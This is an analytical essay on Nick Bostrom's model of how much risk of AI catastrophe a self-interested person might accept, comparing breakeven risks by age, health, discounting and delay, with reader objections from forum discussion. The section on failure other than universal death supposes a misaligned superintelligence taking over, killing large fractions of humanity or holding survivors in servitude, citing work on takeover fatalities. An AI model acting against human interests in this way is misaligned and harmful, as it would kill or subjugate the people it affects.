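# How the AI catastrophe risk worth accepting varies with age, health and life expectancy

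## Choosing between AI now and never

A self-interested person who expects advanced AI to bring a much longer or better life might accept some chance that it kills everyone. The simplest way to work out how large a chance is worth accepting is to assume that either somebody launches superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) today or nobody ever does. A successful launch leads to new medicine that lengthens everyone's life, and a failed one kills everyone at once. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from this "go/no-go" choice and asks when a launch would raise the average remaining lifespan of people who are already alive. The model does not count future generations or people's hopes for their children.

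### The formula and the 97% figure

Someone who turns the launch down can expect L0 more years of life. Someone who takes it dies at once with probability x and otherwise can expect L1 more years, so the launch is worth (1 − x) × L1 years on average. The person is indifferent when the two sides match:

(1 − x) × L1 = L0, which gives x = 1 − L0/L1.

This x is the breakeven probability. The fraction L0/L1 is the smallest chance of surviving the launch that this person should accept.

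Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years and L1 at 1,400. The breakeven chance of survival is then 40/1,400, or just under 3%, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of about 97%. He gets the 40 from world figures by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, and rounding the result.

The 1,400 figure rests on Bostrom's assumption that rejuvenation medicine would permanently keep everyone's death rate at that of healthy people aged 20 to 25. In developed countries, that rate is about 0.05% to 0.08% a year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. When the mortality hazard (the yearly rate of dying) is constant, average remaining life is one divided by the hazard, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400. Individual lifespans would vary widely around that average, with about 7% of people dying in the first century, half dying within 970 years, and one in twenty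 living more than 4,000 years.

Bostrom calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might also reduce infections, accidents and suicides, and because he leaves out more radical ideas such as copying minds into computers. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he conceded that he had "picked somewhat arbitrarily" after a reader pointed out that a million or a billion years would have served as well. Raising L1 to a billion years only moves the breakeven from 97% to almost exactly 100%, but cutting it to 140 years, which would still be an astonishing medical achievement, lowers the breakeven to 71%.

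### Three people and two sizes of prize

The 97% breakeven risk is for an average person with 40 years left. If success gives each person 1,400 years, the breakeven is 95.7% for a 20-year-old with 60 years left, 99.6% for an 85-year-old with 6, and 99.9% for a terminally ill patient with 1. Differences in age and health therefore change the breakeven by about four percentage points.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller prize, a rise in life expectancy of only 20 years, perhaps because ageing remains untreated. His average person then breaks even at a 33% risk of catastrophe. The break-even risk is 25% for the 20-year-old, 77% for the 85-year-old and 95% for the patient. The table applies the same formula to a wider range of prizes.

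| Gain from a successful launch | 20-year-old (60 years left) | 85-year-old (6 years left) | Terminally ill patient (1 year left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 extra year | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 extra years | 7.7% | 45.5% | 83.3% |
| 20 extra years | 25.0% | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| 100 extra years | 62.5% | 94.3% | 99.0% |
| 1,400 years in total | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The pattern follows from writing the breakeven as x = G/(L0 + G), where G is the gain, L1 − L0. When G is well over a thousand years, x is close to 1 whether L0 is 60 years or 1 year. When G is about the size of L0, x depends strongly on L0. The gap between the 20-year-old and the 85-year-old is widest, at 52 percentage points, when the gain is about 19 years (the square root of 60 × 6). Bostrom's 20-year example is therefore almost exactly where age matters most. For smaller gains the gap narrows again, because neither of them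 would risk much.

Age still matters when the prize is huge, but it changes the decision only for somebody who thinks catastrophe nearly certain, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book Bostrom sets out to answer. The 20-year-old needs a 4.3% chance of surviving the launch to accept it, and the terminally ill patient needs 0.07%, a sixty-fold difference. At a 98% risk of death, the 85-year-old and the patient should take the gamble and the 20-year-old should decline. At 20%, 50% or 90%, all three should take it. With a 20-year prize, however, their best choices differ at every risk between 25% and 95%.

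Bostrom's central comparison likens launching AI to heart surgery for a patient with advanced coronary disease who can otherwise expect to live several more months. A terminally ill person is in nearly the same position, but a healthy 20-year-old is not. The 20-year-old would accept a risk like the heart patient's because of the assumed 1,400 years of life.

The table assumes that a modest success gives everyone the same number of extra years, but medicine might instead restore everyone to a remaining life expectancy of 60 years. The 20-year-old, who already has that, would then gain nothing and should accept no risk. The breakeven would be 90% for the 85-year-old and 98% for the patient. Partial rejuvenation might well look more like this than like an equal gain for everyone, since it repairs damage that the young have not yet suffered.

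One reader of the forum version asked why the arithmetic gives everyone the longer life when cost, class or nationality might keep most people from it. The formula can account for this, because L1 is the life expectancy of a particular person after a success. If success brings the 1,400-year life with a probability of one in ten and otherwise changes nothing, the 20-year-old's L1 falls to 194 years and the breakeven to 69%. The 85-year-old's breakeven is still 96%, and the patient's 99%. Uncertainty about access therefore brings back part of the age difference by lowering the risk the young would accept.

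### When present life is poor

Years differ in how good they are, and Bostrom's general formula allows for this. He gives life before AI a positive quality weight q0 and life after a successful launch a weight q1. He also writes mortality as hazards: m0 before AI and m1 after. With constant hazards, average remaining life is 1/m0 without a launch and 1/m1 after a successful one, so a person is indifferent when

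(1 − x) × q1/m1 = q0/m0, which gives x = 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

With equal weights, this reduces to the earlier formula. A constant hazard describes a 20-year-old poorly, since their yearly risk of dying starts very low and rises for decades. This inaccuracy doesn't affect the choice between now and never, because the result depends only on the average number of years.

Bostrom tabulates the breakeven for his average person at three levels of improvement in quality.

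| Quality of life after AI, compared with now | L1 = 1,400 years | L1 = 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The formula uses only the product of quality and length of life, so doubling the quality ratio has the same effect as halving the years a person has left. Poor health now therefore raises the acceptable risk, as old age does. Suppose a 20-year-old has a chronic illness that leaves 60 years of life but makes each worth half a healthy year, for a total of 30 healthy years. If a launch would cure the illness and add 20 years, the breakeven risk is 62.5%, against 25% for a healthy person of the same age. If it would instead give either person 1,400 healthy years, the breakevens are 97.9% and 95.7%. If it would cure the illness without adding any years, the ill person should accept up to a 50% risk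 of death and the healthy person none.

A seriously ill young person can have reason to accept a higher risk of AI catastrophe than a healthy old person. If AI would add 20 years of life, a 20-year-old whose illness makes each year worth a fifth of a healthy one breaks even at an 85% risk, compared with 77% for a healthy 85-year-old. The two break-even risks are equal when each of the young person's years is worth about 0.31 of a healthy one.

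These weights are illustrative. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable can rationally accept more risk than people who are comfortable, but he gives no measured weights for particular illnesses. The only evidence he cites is from Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who interviewed hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which implies a weight of at least 11/12, or about 0.92. A weight of 0.92 raises the breakeven for the 85-year-old with a 20-year gain only from 77% to 79%. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated their reluctance to give up time, and survivors who were asked again a year later would give up even less. An outsider who guesses a sick person's quality weight may well set it too low, and so overestimate that person's willingness to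 take the gamble.

Nobody can measure the weight on life after AI, and a large weight has the same effect as a large L1. If life after AI were ten times as good, then with a 20-year gain in life expectancy the acceptable risk would be 92.5% for the healthy 20-year-old, 98% for the 85-year-old and above 99% for the patient. Most of the age difference would disappear again.

### When failure is something other than universal death

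All of these figures are based on the assumption that failure means certain death. In his conclusion, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, might not kill everyone. The tolerable probability of misalignment would then be higher, "plausibly as high as 100%". In a footnote, he suggests reading the risk more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that dies.

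Whether 100% is right depends on how the survivors live, which the footnote does not specify. Suppose a failed launch kills half of all people at random and the rest return to their old lives. With a 20-year gain from success, the tolerable probability of failure rises from 25% to 40% for the 20-year-old, from 77% to 87% for the 85-year-old and from 95% to 98% for the patient. It cannot reach 100%, because a certain failure would offer only the old life or death. Accepting a certain failure that kills half of humanity would make sense only for a person who could expect to live more than twice as long as before if they survived. The 20-year-old would need more than 120 years as a survivor, the 85-year-old more than 12 and the patient more than 2. Bostrom's 100% is therefore easiest to defend for people who are close to death, and for the young it requires a misaligned AI that keeps its survivors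 alive for a very long time. Survival might also not be random, since a takeover that disrupted hospitals would probably kill the terminally ill patient first.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is one of the works Bostrom cites on this point. It argues that a takeover would kill large fractions of humanity but that literal extinction seems unlikely, and it describes itself as low-effort and very speculative. It also suggests that expecting 25% of people to die rather than 90% probably should not change anyone's actions much. This is correct for a self-interested person who expects AI to bring 1,400 years of life, and who expects survivors of a takeover to share in them, because both death rates are below even the 20-year-old's breakeven. If AI instead added only 20 years, which survivors would also get, the difference would be decisive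 for the 20-year-old. At a 25% death rate, even a certain takeover would just break even, while at 90% the highest tolerable probability of takeover is 28%.

Failure could also be worse than death. One reader of the forum version objected that Bostrom had left out outcomes such as permanent servitude, which the reader thought would typically result from near misses, for instance if a few powerful people aligned an AI to themselves alone. A second reader replied that servitude has no economic purpose once machines do everything better. The first answered that the motive would be dominance, which abundance does not remove. A third supposed that Bostrom had set such fates aside as "arcane", his term for topics like aliens, simulation theory and infinite ethics. That defence is weak because, as another reader observed, fates worse than death happen every day, and the medical powers Bostrom assumes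 would make far worse ones possible.

Bostrom's formula has no term for this, but one is easy to add. Let failure be as bad as losing H good years on top of dying, so that death itself counts as zero and the failed outcome as −H. The person is now indifferent when (1 − x) × L1 − x × H = L0, which gives

x = (L1 − L0)/(L1 + H).

A natural value for H is 1,400, which describes a failure that keeps people alive as long as a success would, with each year as bad as a year of success is good. The breakevens then fall by roughly half, to 47.9% for the 20-year-old, 49.8% for the 85-year-old and 50.0% for the patient, and the gap between the youngest and the sickest shrinks to about two points. If success adds only 20 years of life and H stays at 1,400, all three should refuse any risk above about 1.4%.

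Few people think that every failure would be of this kind. If one in ten were, and the others killed everyone, the average harm would be a tenth of H. Under the 1,400-year assumption, the breakevens would then be 87% for the 20-year-old and about 91% for the other two. That small share of terrible outcomes lowers the 20-year-old's breakeven by nearly nine points, about twice the whole effect of age and illness under the same assumption. A self-interested person who accepts that assumption has more reason to worry about what kind of failure might occur than about their own age.

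### What the 97% figure claims

One reader took the forum version to mean that a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable, and compared this to killing many people to benefit a few. Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model "is not meant to show" this and that saying so would risk being highly misleading. He said the model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. He added that it ignores how gains and losses fall on different people, and that extra years may be worth less the more of them a person has. The reader accepted part of this, and said he had meant that the risk was acceptable under the model, not to Bostrom himself.

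The reply is right about the algebra, but Bostrom's own wording supports the other interpretation. He headed the two tables of breakevens "Acceptable AI-risk", and in the abstract he writes that high probabilities of catastrophe are often "worth accepting". He has since softened at least one sentence. In the PDF he wrote that, once benefits and risks are both counted, it "becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the later forum version it "becomes plausible". The later wording is better because, although the arithmetic is certain, the result depends on L1, how failure would go and who would share in success, and nobody knows any of these.

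Haggstrom is less forgiving in *Full speed ahead!*. He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless policy conclusions as mere results of a calculation. He also doubts that the calculation captures what people want. He writes that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey, but he is probably not far wrong. Bostrom holds that stated preferences need not match a person's narrow self-interest, since people may misjudge the facts or care about a grandchild. That is fair, but it means the breakeven cannot predict what the three people would choose, and Haggstrom objects to the paternalism of using it to override their choices.

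The formula can also be tested without considering anyone else's welfare. If L1 is exactly twice L0, the breakeven risk is 50% at every age, which amounts to a coin flip between doubling one's remaining life and dying now. Bostrom writes that few people would take that bet, even with a modest bonus added. The 97% figure thus depends on valuing a 1,400-year life at exactly 35 times a 40-year one, an assumption he relaxes in later models. It also depends on "never" being the only alternative. A person who could wait for a safer launch might reasonably refuse to launch today even if the risk were much lower than 97%.

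## Choosing between AI now and later

Many people would rather wait until AI is safer than choose between launching it now and never. Bostrom's heart patient could likewise postpone the operation in the hope of a better method, but might die first. In his timing model, somebody can launch superintelligence at any date, and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. A person's breakeven is the risk at which launching today and waiting a little longer are equally good. It is lower than the now-or-never breakeven because someone who turns down a launch today can accept a safer one later. The difference is largest for young people, who are the most likely to live until then.

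### The launch-now threshold

The rule in Bostrom's Appendix A follows from comparing the cost of a short delay with its benefits. A launch today is worth (1 − x) × L1 years. While people wait, a person dies at the yearly rate m0 and so misses the launch, which costs m0 × (1 − x) × L1 years per year of delay. Meanwhile the risk falls at the rate r × x, which is worth r × x × L1 years. The person also lives through the waiting time, which adds one year per year of delay. Launching now is better when the cost is larger than the two benefits together:

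m0 × (1 − x) × L1 > r × x × L1 + 1.

Dividing by L1 turns the last term into 1/L1, which is m1, the death rate after a successful launch. Solving for x then gives

x < (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

If safety never improves, r is zero and the right-hand side becomes 1 − m1/m0, the now-or-never breakeven. The table covers cases where safety does improve. Each person in it has a constant death rate of one divided by their remaining years, as Bostrom assumes for his average person.

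| Yearly fall in risk | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 76% | 95% |
| 20% | 7% | 43% | 82% |
| 50% | 2% | 19% | 59% |

If the risk falls by 5% a year, the chance to wait lowers each person's breakeven about as much as cutting the gain from a successful launch to 20 extra years would. The thresholds are almost the same as the now-or-never breakevens for a 20-year gain in life expectancy, which were 25%, 77% and 95%. This is because m1 is tiny, so the threshold is close to G/(L0 + G), where G is 1/r, or 19.5 years. A much longer life after AI would hardly raise the thresholds, because it makes reaching the launch and surviving it matter more by the same proportion. If L1 were a million years, the 20-year-old's threshold would rise only from 23% to 25%.

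When today's risk, p0, is above the threshold, the model also says how long to wait. The average number of years a person can expect from a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))/m1.

The first term counts the years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive for it, the chance that it succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. The best date is

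t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

which is the moment when the risk has fallen to the threshold.

For the average person with 40 years left, Bostrom finds mostly short delays. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this person should wait about 8 months when it starts at 20%, 9.4 years when it starts at 50%, and 15.5 years when it starts at 95%. (One entry in his table looks like a misprint. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, the same as its neighbour, while the formula gives about 31.)

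### Why a constant death rate misleads the young

A constant hazard gives the 20-year-old a 1.7% chance of dying each year. Bostrom's own figure for healthy people aged 20 to 25 is 0.05% to 0.08%. At 1.7% a year, 15% of 20-year-olds would die before they turned 30 and 43% before they turned 54. At recent US death rates, about 1% and 7% would. The constant hazard gives the right average lifespan, which is enough for the choice between AI now and never, but it does so by moving deaths from old age into youth. In a choice between now and later, it therefore overstates young people's risk of dying while they wait.

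The derivation above still works when death rates change with age, as long as m0 is the person's death rate when they decide. For a healthy 20-year-old, m0 is already as low as Bostrom's m1, so the threshold is zero. A successful launch would not make the coming year safer for them, and its benefits would begin only when they started to age. The average US 20-year-old has a slightly higher death rate, just under 0.1% a year, which puts the threshold at about 0.3% if the risk of a launch falls by 5% a year.

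Assuming a constant hazard also overstates an 85-year-old's current risk, though by much less. It implies a 17% chance of dying each year, while the US figure at that age is about 8% to 10%. Using the US figure lowers the threshold from 76% to between 60% and 65%. The patient's threshold stays near 95% if the illness could kill at any time. A patient who was almost sure to survive six months and then die soon afterwards would have a low threshold today and a very high one in six months.

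Middle-aged people have thresholds closer to the 20-year-old's than to the 85-year-old's. A 40-year-old in the United States has about 40 years left, like Bostrom's average person, but a yearly death rate of only 0.2%. Their threshold is between 2% and 3%, whereas the constant hazard gives 32%. Haggstrom gives his age as 58, when the threshold is about 12%. If the risk were higher than that, opposing a rapid launch would be in his narrow self-interest, quite apart from his concern for future generations. Bostrom notes that young and healthy people could tolerate longer delays, but he doesn't calculate how much longer. His finding that delays are usually modest doesn't hold for them.

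The near-zero threshold depends on medicine that makes old people young again. Suppose it could only stop ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate they had on the day of the launch. A 20-year-old would then lose a lot by waiting, because someone who stopped ageing at 54 could expect only about 180 more years. If g is the yearly rate at which a person's death rate rises with age, the threshold becomes g/(g + m0 + r), which is between 45% and 50% for the 20-year-old and a little over 40% for the 85-year-old. Age would therefore make little difference.

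### How long a 20-year-old should wait

Suppose a launch today carries a 50% risk, which falls by 5% a year to 30% after 10 years and 18% after 20. A 20-year-old who accepts the risk now would get 700 years of life on average. As the person ages, their death rate rises from just under 0.1% to about 0.55% at age 54, and the threshold rises with it. The falling risk meets the rising threshold after about 34 years, when both are near 9%.

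The 20-year-old has about a 7% chance of dying before then. The chance of living to the launch and surviving it rises from 50% to 85%, and the average number of years left rises from 700 to about 1,220. Assuming a constant hazard would put the launch after 15 years, at a risk of 23%. Launching that early would lower the 20-year-old's life expectancy by about 150 years compared with the best date. The exact date matters less once the wait is long enough, since launching after 30 or 40 years gives a life expectancy within 20 years of the best result.

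The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of safety progress, again starting from a 50% risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, actual death rates | Risk at launch | Best wait, constant hazard | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 years | 35% | None | 50% |
| 2% | 37 years | 24% | 7 years | 43% |
| 5% | 34 years | 9% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 28 years | 3% | 13 years | 13% |
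| 20% | 20 years | 0.6% | 9 years | 7% |

Faster safety progress shortens the wait because the risk becomes negligible sooner. Slower progress leaves the wait at between 35 and 40 years, but the 20-year-old then has to accept a far more dangerous launch, because by their late fifties ageing has become a serious threat. Even with no safety progress, a 20-year-old would do slightly better to wait about 12 years, because the gamble would be just as good at 32 and the years in between are nearly free of risk. This wait adds only about two years to the 700.

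At a 50% risk of catastrophe, the 85-year-old and the patient should both want AI launched today. At 80%, the 85-year-old should wait about three years, but the patient should still launch immediately.

As a person waits, the risk falls and each year shortens the remaining delay by a year, so a model like this would not have them postpone the launch forever. Endless postponement could happen, however, if the decision always belonged to people in their early twenties, whose threshold stays near zero. One reader of the forum version worried that it would happen in general, arguing that if the model recommends a three-year delay today, it will recommend another three years next year, since it only considers whoever is alive at the time. Bostrom raises a similar possibility in a footnote, that if the people with influence are never very old or very sick, each generation of them may find its own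 reasons to wait.

### How much safety a delay must buy

By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about m0 × (1 − x) − m1. When the risk is 20%, this threshold is practically zero for the 20-year-old and 7 percentage points for the 85-year-old. The patient would need a cut of nearly 7 points to justify a delay of a single month. As the risk rises, a smaller cut is enough, because missing a launch is a smaller loss when it would probably have killed everyone. At a 90% risk, a cut of less than 1 point would justify a year's wait for the 85-year-old.

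In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to coordinate on the pace of AI progress. Suppose a coordinated slowdown delayed a launch by two years, and that without the delay the launch would have carried a 20% risk of catastrophe.

| | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|
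| Chance of dying during the two years | 0.2% | 17% | 86% |
| Cut in the 20% risk that repays the delay | At most 0.2 points | 16 points | No cut is enough |
| Change in life expectancy if the risk falls by 5% a year | +27 years | −166 years | −964 years |
| Longest delay worth accepting to remove the whole 20% | About 50 years | Just over 2 years | Under 3 months |

For the 20-year-old, the delay must cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points to offset the chance of dying during it. Counting the two years of ordinary life as a benefit of the delay lowers the required cut to almost nothing. For the 85-year-old, the delay would have to reduce the risk from 20% to about 4%, a fall of more than 50% a year. The patient would be worse off waiting even if the delay made AI perfectly safe, because only 14% of people in that position would survive the two years.

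A young person's decision therefore depends mostly on whether a slowdown reduces the risk at all. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or computing power might accumulate and make later progress more abrupt. A slowdown that raised the risk by one percentage point would reduce the 20-year-old's life expectancy by about 14 years, far more than the two-year wait itself would.

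The timing of a pause also matters, because Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a complete system to study but before anyone deploys it widely. In one set of assumptions, the risk then falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, even the terminally ill patient should accept a pause of about one month. The 85-year-old should accept about 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 26%, and the 20-year-old about 29 years, which lowers it to 13%. A short pause at this stage is therefore in the interest of all three, but a two-year slowdown with ordinary safety progress is not in the interest of all three.

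Waiting can also give people time to learn how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. He treats risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely, for an average of 50%. By Bayes' rule, a single pass would lower the estimate to about 20%, and a single failure would raise it to about 80%. If such a test were available at once and safety then improved by 5% a year, the 85-year-old should want to launch after a pass and wait after a failure. The result would not change the decision for the patient, who should want to launch, or for the 20-year-old, who should want to wait.

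### Who would live to see a launch

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so people may die before the choice arises. In 2023 a pseudonymous forum writer born in 2001 built a Monte Carlo model, which simulates many possible futures and counts how often each outcome occurs. In the model, people die at the rates in US life tables for men until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The model draws the arrival date from a distribution fitted to forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, with a median of 2034. The later AGI arrives, the higher the chance of surviving it, up to a limit of 98%. If humanity survives, there is an 80% chance that ageing is eventually solved, after an average delay of five years.

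For someone born in 2001, the model gives a 10% chance of dying before AGI, a 35% chance of dying because of it, and a 43% chance of living to see ageing solved. In most of the remaining 12%, the person survives AGI but nobody ever solves ageing. People born earlier are more likely to die before AGI arrives. For anyone born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes are death from AGI and the option of a very long life.

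The writer added an appendix to explain why these results do not favour acceleration. Launching AGI earlier would save some people who would otherwise have died before it arrived, but would kill some who would have survived a later, safer launch. Among people born in 2001, earlier arrival could save at most the 10% who die before AGI, while better safety could save up to 35%. The writer therefore thought that safety research and a healthy lifestyle were much better than acceleration, even for the vast majority of purely selfish people. The writer also concedes that delay may not always improve safety.

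That conclusion holds for the young, but for older people it depends on pessimistic inputs. In a second version of the model, AGI arrives around 2056 and the risk of extinction falls from 15% in 2023 to 1% in 2060. Most people then have only a 1% to 4% chance of dying from AGI, and dying before it arrives becomes one of their two most likely fates. The extinction risk falls by about 7% of its value each year and would be 12% in 2026. At that pace, a 65-year-old with a US death rate of 1.3% a year would accept a risk of up to about 14%, and so would prefer to launch now if that were possible. The 20-year-old would still prefer to wait.

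The 2034 median is slightly later than current forecasts on the same site. In July 2026, Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a much later median of 2050 among its experts, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives before 2100. The gap between 2032 and 2050 matters most to an 85-year-old, who has roughly an even chance of living until October 2032 and almost none of living until 2050. It matters less to a 20-year-old, who has about a 99% chance of reaching the first date and a 96% chance of reaching the second, or to the patient, who will probably die before either.

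Whether a selfish person should accept a high risk now depends on which later launch dates are possible. In another forum post from 2023, a 55-year-old can have AGI today with a 50% risk of extinction, or in 70 years with a 1% risk. The writer suggests that a selfish person might choose today, since they would otherwise live only another 15 to 50 years. With only those two dates, this is correct, because a launch when the person would be 125 is the same to them as no launch. But AGI could also be launched at some date in between, and a risk that falls from 50% to 1% over 70 years falls by about 5.4% a year. The 55-year-old's yearly death rate is about 0.6%, so launching today is best only if today's risk is below about 9%. The best plan is to wait about 14 years, until the risk is 23%. This raises the person's life expectancy from 700 years to about 945, even after allowing for a 14% chance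 of dying first. When someone else made a similar case for acceleration to people over 50, one commenter replied that they could enjoy their fifties and take the gamble once they had less to lose.

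## Discounting and the declining value of extra years

If a successful launch brings 1,400 years of life, the now-or-never breakevens for the three people are all above 95%. They are this close together only because the formula gives the thousandth year of life the same weight as the coming year. Many people care less about later years, either because those years are far away or because they would already have lived so long. Either attitude lowers the 20-year-old's breakeven more than it lowers the other two.

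### Breakevens with a discount rate

At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as the coming year, and a year a thousand years away counts less than a trillionth as much. Bostrom uses the rate for pure time preference, meaning that a person cares less about something just because it happens later. The rate excludes the chance of dying first, which the mortality hazard already covers. He treats 1.5% as low, 3% as medium and 5% as high.

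With a constant hazard m and a discount rate ρ, the rest of a person's life is worth 1/(m + ρ) discounted years. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400-year life is worth about 32.6 discounted years and an endless life 33.3, so the exact length of a very long life hardly matters. In the forum comments, Bostrom noted that his fuller models, which include discounting, would not always recommend an immediate launch even if lifespans reached a billion years.

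Without AI, a 20-year-old who is sure to live another 60 years has (1 − e^(−0.03 × 60))/0.03, or 27.8, discounted years. The breakeven is therefore 1 − 27.8/32.6, or about 15%. For the other two people, the table instead assumes constant death rates.

| Discount rate | Quality of life after AI | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The same | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
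| 1.5% | The same | 38% | 91% | 98% |
| 3% | The same | 15% | 84% | 97% |
| 5% | The same | 4% | 77% | 95% |
| 1.5% | Twice as good | 69% | 96% | 99% |
| 3% | Twice as good | 57% | 92% | 99% |
| 5% | Twice as good | 52% | 88% | 98% |

At a 3% discount rate, the 20-year-old's expected life without a launch is already worth 85% of what a successful launch could offer, while the patient's is worth only 3%. Even a 0.5% rate lowers the 20-year-old's breakeven risk to 70%. Someone who thinks it irrational to care less about their later years can keep the original figures only by rejecting discounting almost completely.

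If life after AI is twice as good, the breakeven risk cannot fall below 50% at any discount rate. A very impatient person considers only the next few years, and a successful launch would double the value of those years too.

With discounting, the pattern of death rates affects even the choice between now and never. At actual US death rates, the 20-year-old's breakeven risk at a 3% discount rate is about 17% instead of 15%. A constant hazard would raise it to 34%, because it moves some deaths into youth, where discounting gives them the most weight. For Bostrom's average person, who has a constant hazard and 40 years left, discounting at 3% lowers the breakeven from 97% to 44%.

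### When impatience favours speed

Bostrom finds that discounting delays the best launch date when AI only lengthens life, because it gives less weight to the centuries after a launch and so makes protecting the next few decades relatively more important. When AI also makes life much better, discounting can bring the date forward, because it makes a person less willing to wait for that better life.

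Suppose that life after AI is k times as good as life now. The rule in Bostrom's Appendix C is then to launch now if

x < [m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/k] / (m0 + ρ + r).

When k is 1, the discount rate cancels out of the top of the fraction and stays in the bottom, so a higher rate always lowers the threshold. When k is larger, the rate raises the top as well. Comparing the two effects shows that a higher discount rate favours an earlier launch when

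k > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r.

Bostrom gives no such formula, but his tables agree with it. For his average person, a higher discount rate shortens the best wait only if life becomes at least 1.2 times as good when the risk falls by 10% a year, or 3.4 times as good when it falls by 1% a year. A life twice as good lies between these thresholds, so his tables for it show both effects. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. When it starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the same change lengthens the wait from 21.9 years to 31.4.

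The next table gives launch-now thresholds for the three people when the risk falls by 5% a year. It uses the actual US death rate for the 20-year-old and constant death rates for the others.

| Quality of life after AI | Discount rate | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | None | 0.3% | 76% | 95% |
| The same | 3% | 0.2% | 67% | 92% |
| Twice as good | None | 1% | 76% | 95% |
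| Twice as good | 3% | 19% | 73% | 94% |
| Ten times as good | None | 1.5% | 76% | 95% |
| Ten times as good | 3% | 34% | 78% | 95% |

At this rate of safety progress, discounting favours speed for the 20-year-old if quality of life improves almost at all. The 85-year-old needs a life 4.2 times as good, and the patient needs one about 20 times as good. The 20-year-old's threshold is so low because someone that age is very unlikely to die soon and, without discounting, loses almost nothing by waiting. With a 3% discount rate and a much better life on offer, discounting becomes the main reason not to wait.

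If the risk starts at 50%, a 20-year-old who doesn't discount should wait about 34 years. With a 3% discount rate, the wait is about 37 years if life after AI is no better than life now, and about 18 years if it is twice as good. At that rate, the highest risk worth accepting for this person cannot exceed 38%, however good life becomes.

Bostrom later lists people with high discount rates, along with the old and the sick, among those who should prefer an earlier launch. By his own formula, this is true only if life improves enough. The people with the highest discount rates should accept slightly less risk than those with low rates, unless they expect life after AI to be about 20 times as good as life now.

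His models also assume a constant discount rate. In a footnote, he notes that people often discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant one. His example is a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water, which would imply a discount rate of around 50% a minute. Someone who discounts this way might sincerely plan to accept the gamble in 18 years, then put it off each time the date arrived.

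### Curvature and the evidence for it

Extra years can also lose value because a person already has many. Unlike impatience, this would apply even to someone who cared equally about every date.

Health economists usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by a quality weight. *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality* (Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson, 1997) showed that the standard QALY measure follows from a single condition, that people are neutral towards risks to their length of life in every state of health. Someone who met this condition would be indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them, which Bostrom expects most people to refuse.

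Doctor et al. (2004) reported that tests of the standard model of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) had generally gone against its assumptions. In *The Validity of QALYs under Nonexpected Utility*, Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005) found that the value people put on a lifespan rises less than in proportion to its length. They designed their tests to work even for people whose choices violate expected utility theory, so the result is unlikely to come from how people treat probabilities.

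Bostrom models the declining value of extra years with a power function, which values T years as T^0.74 (a curvature of 0.26). He chose the exponent from the middle of the usual estimates, which range from 0.65 to 0.85. He cites Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006), who found that a power function predicted people's choices best overall. The blog Healthcare Economist gives an exponent of about 0.75 in a summary of Bleichrodt's work.

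With curvature, the now-or-never breakeven becomes

x = 1 − (L0/L1)^0.74.

Someone with this preference accepts at most a 40% risk of death to double their remaining life. To accept a 50% risk, they would want about two and a half times their remaining years. The table applies the same curve to the three people, and its last row uses the medium settings from Bostrom's main model.

| How the person values years | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
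|---|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
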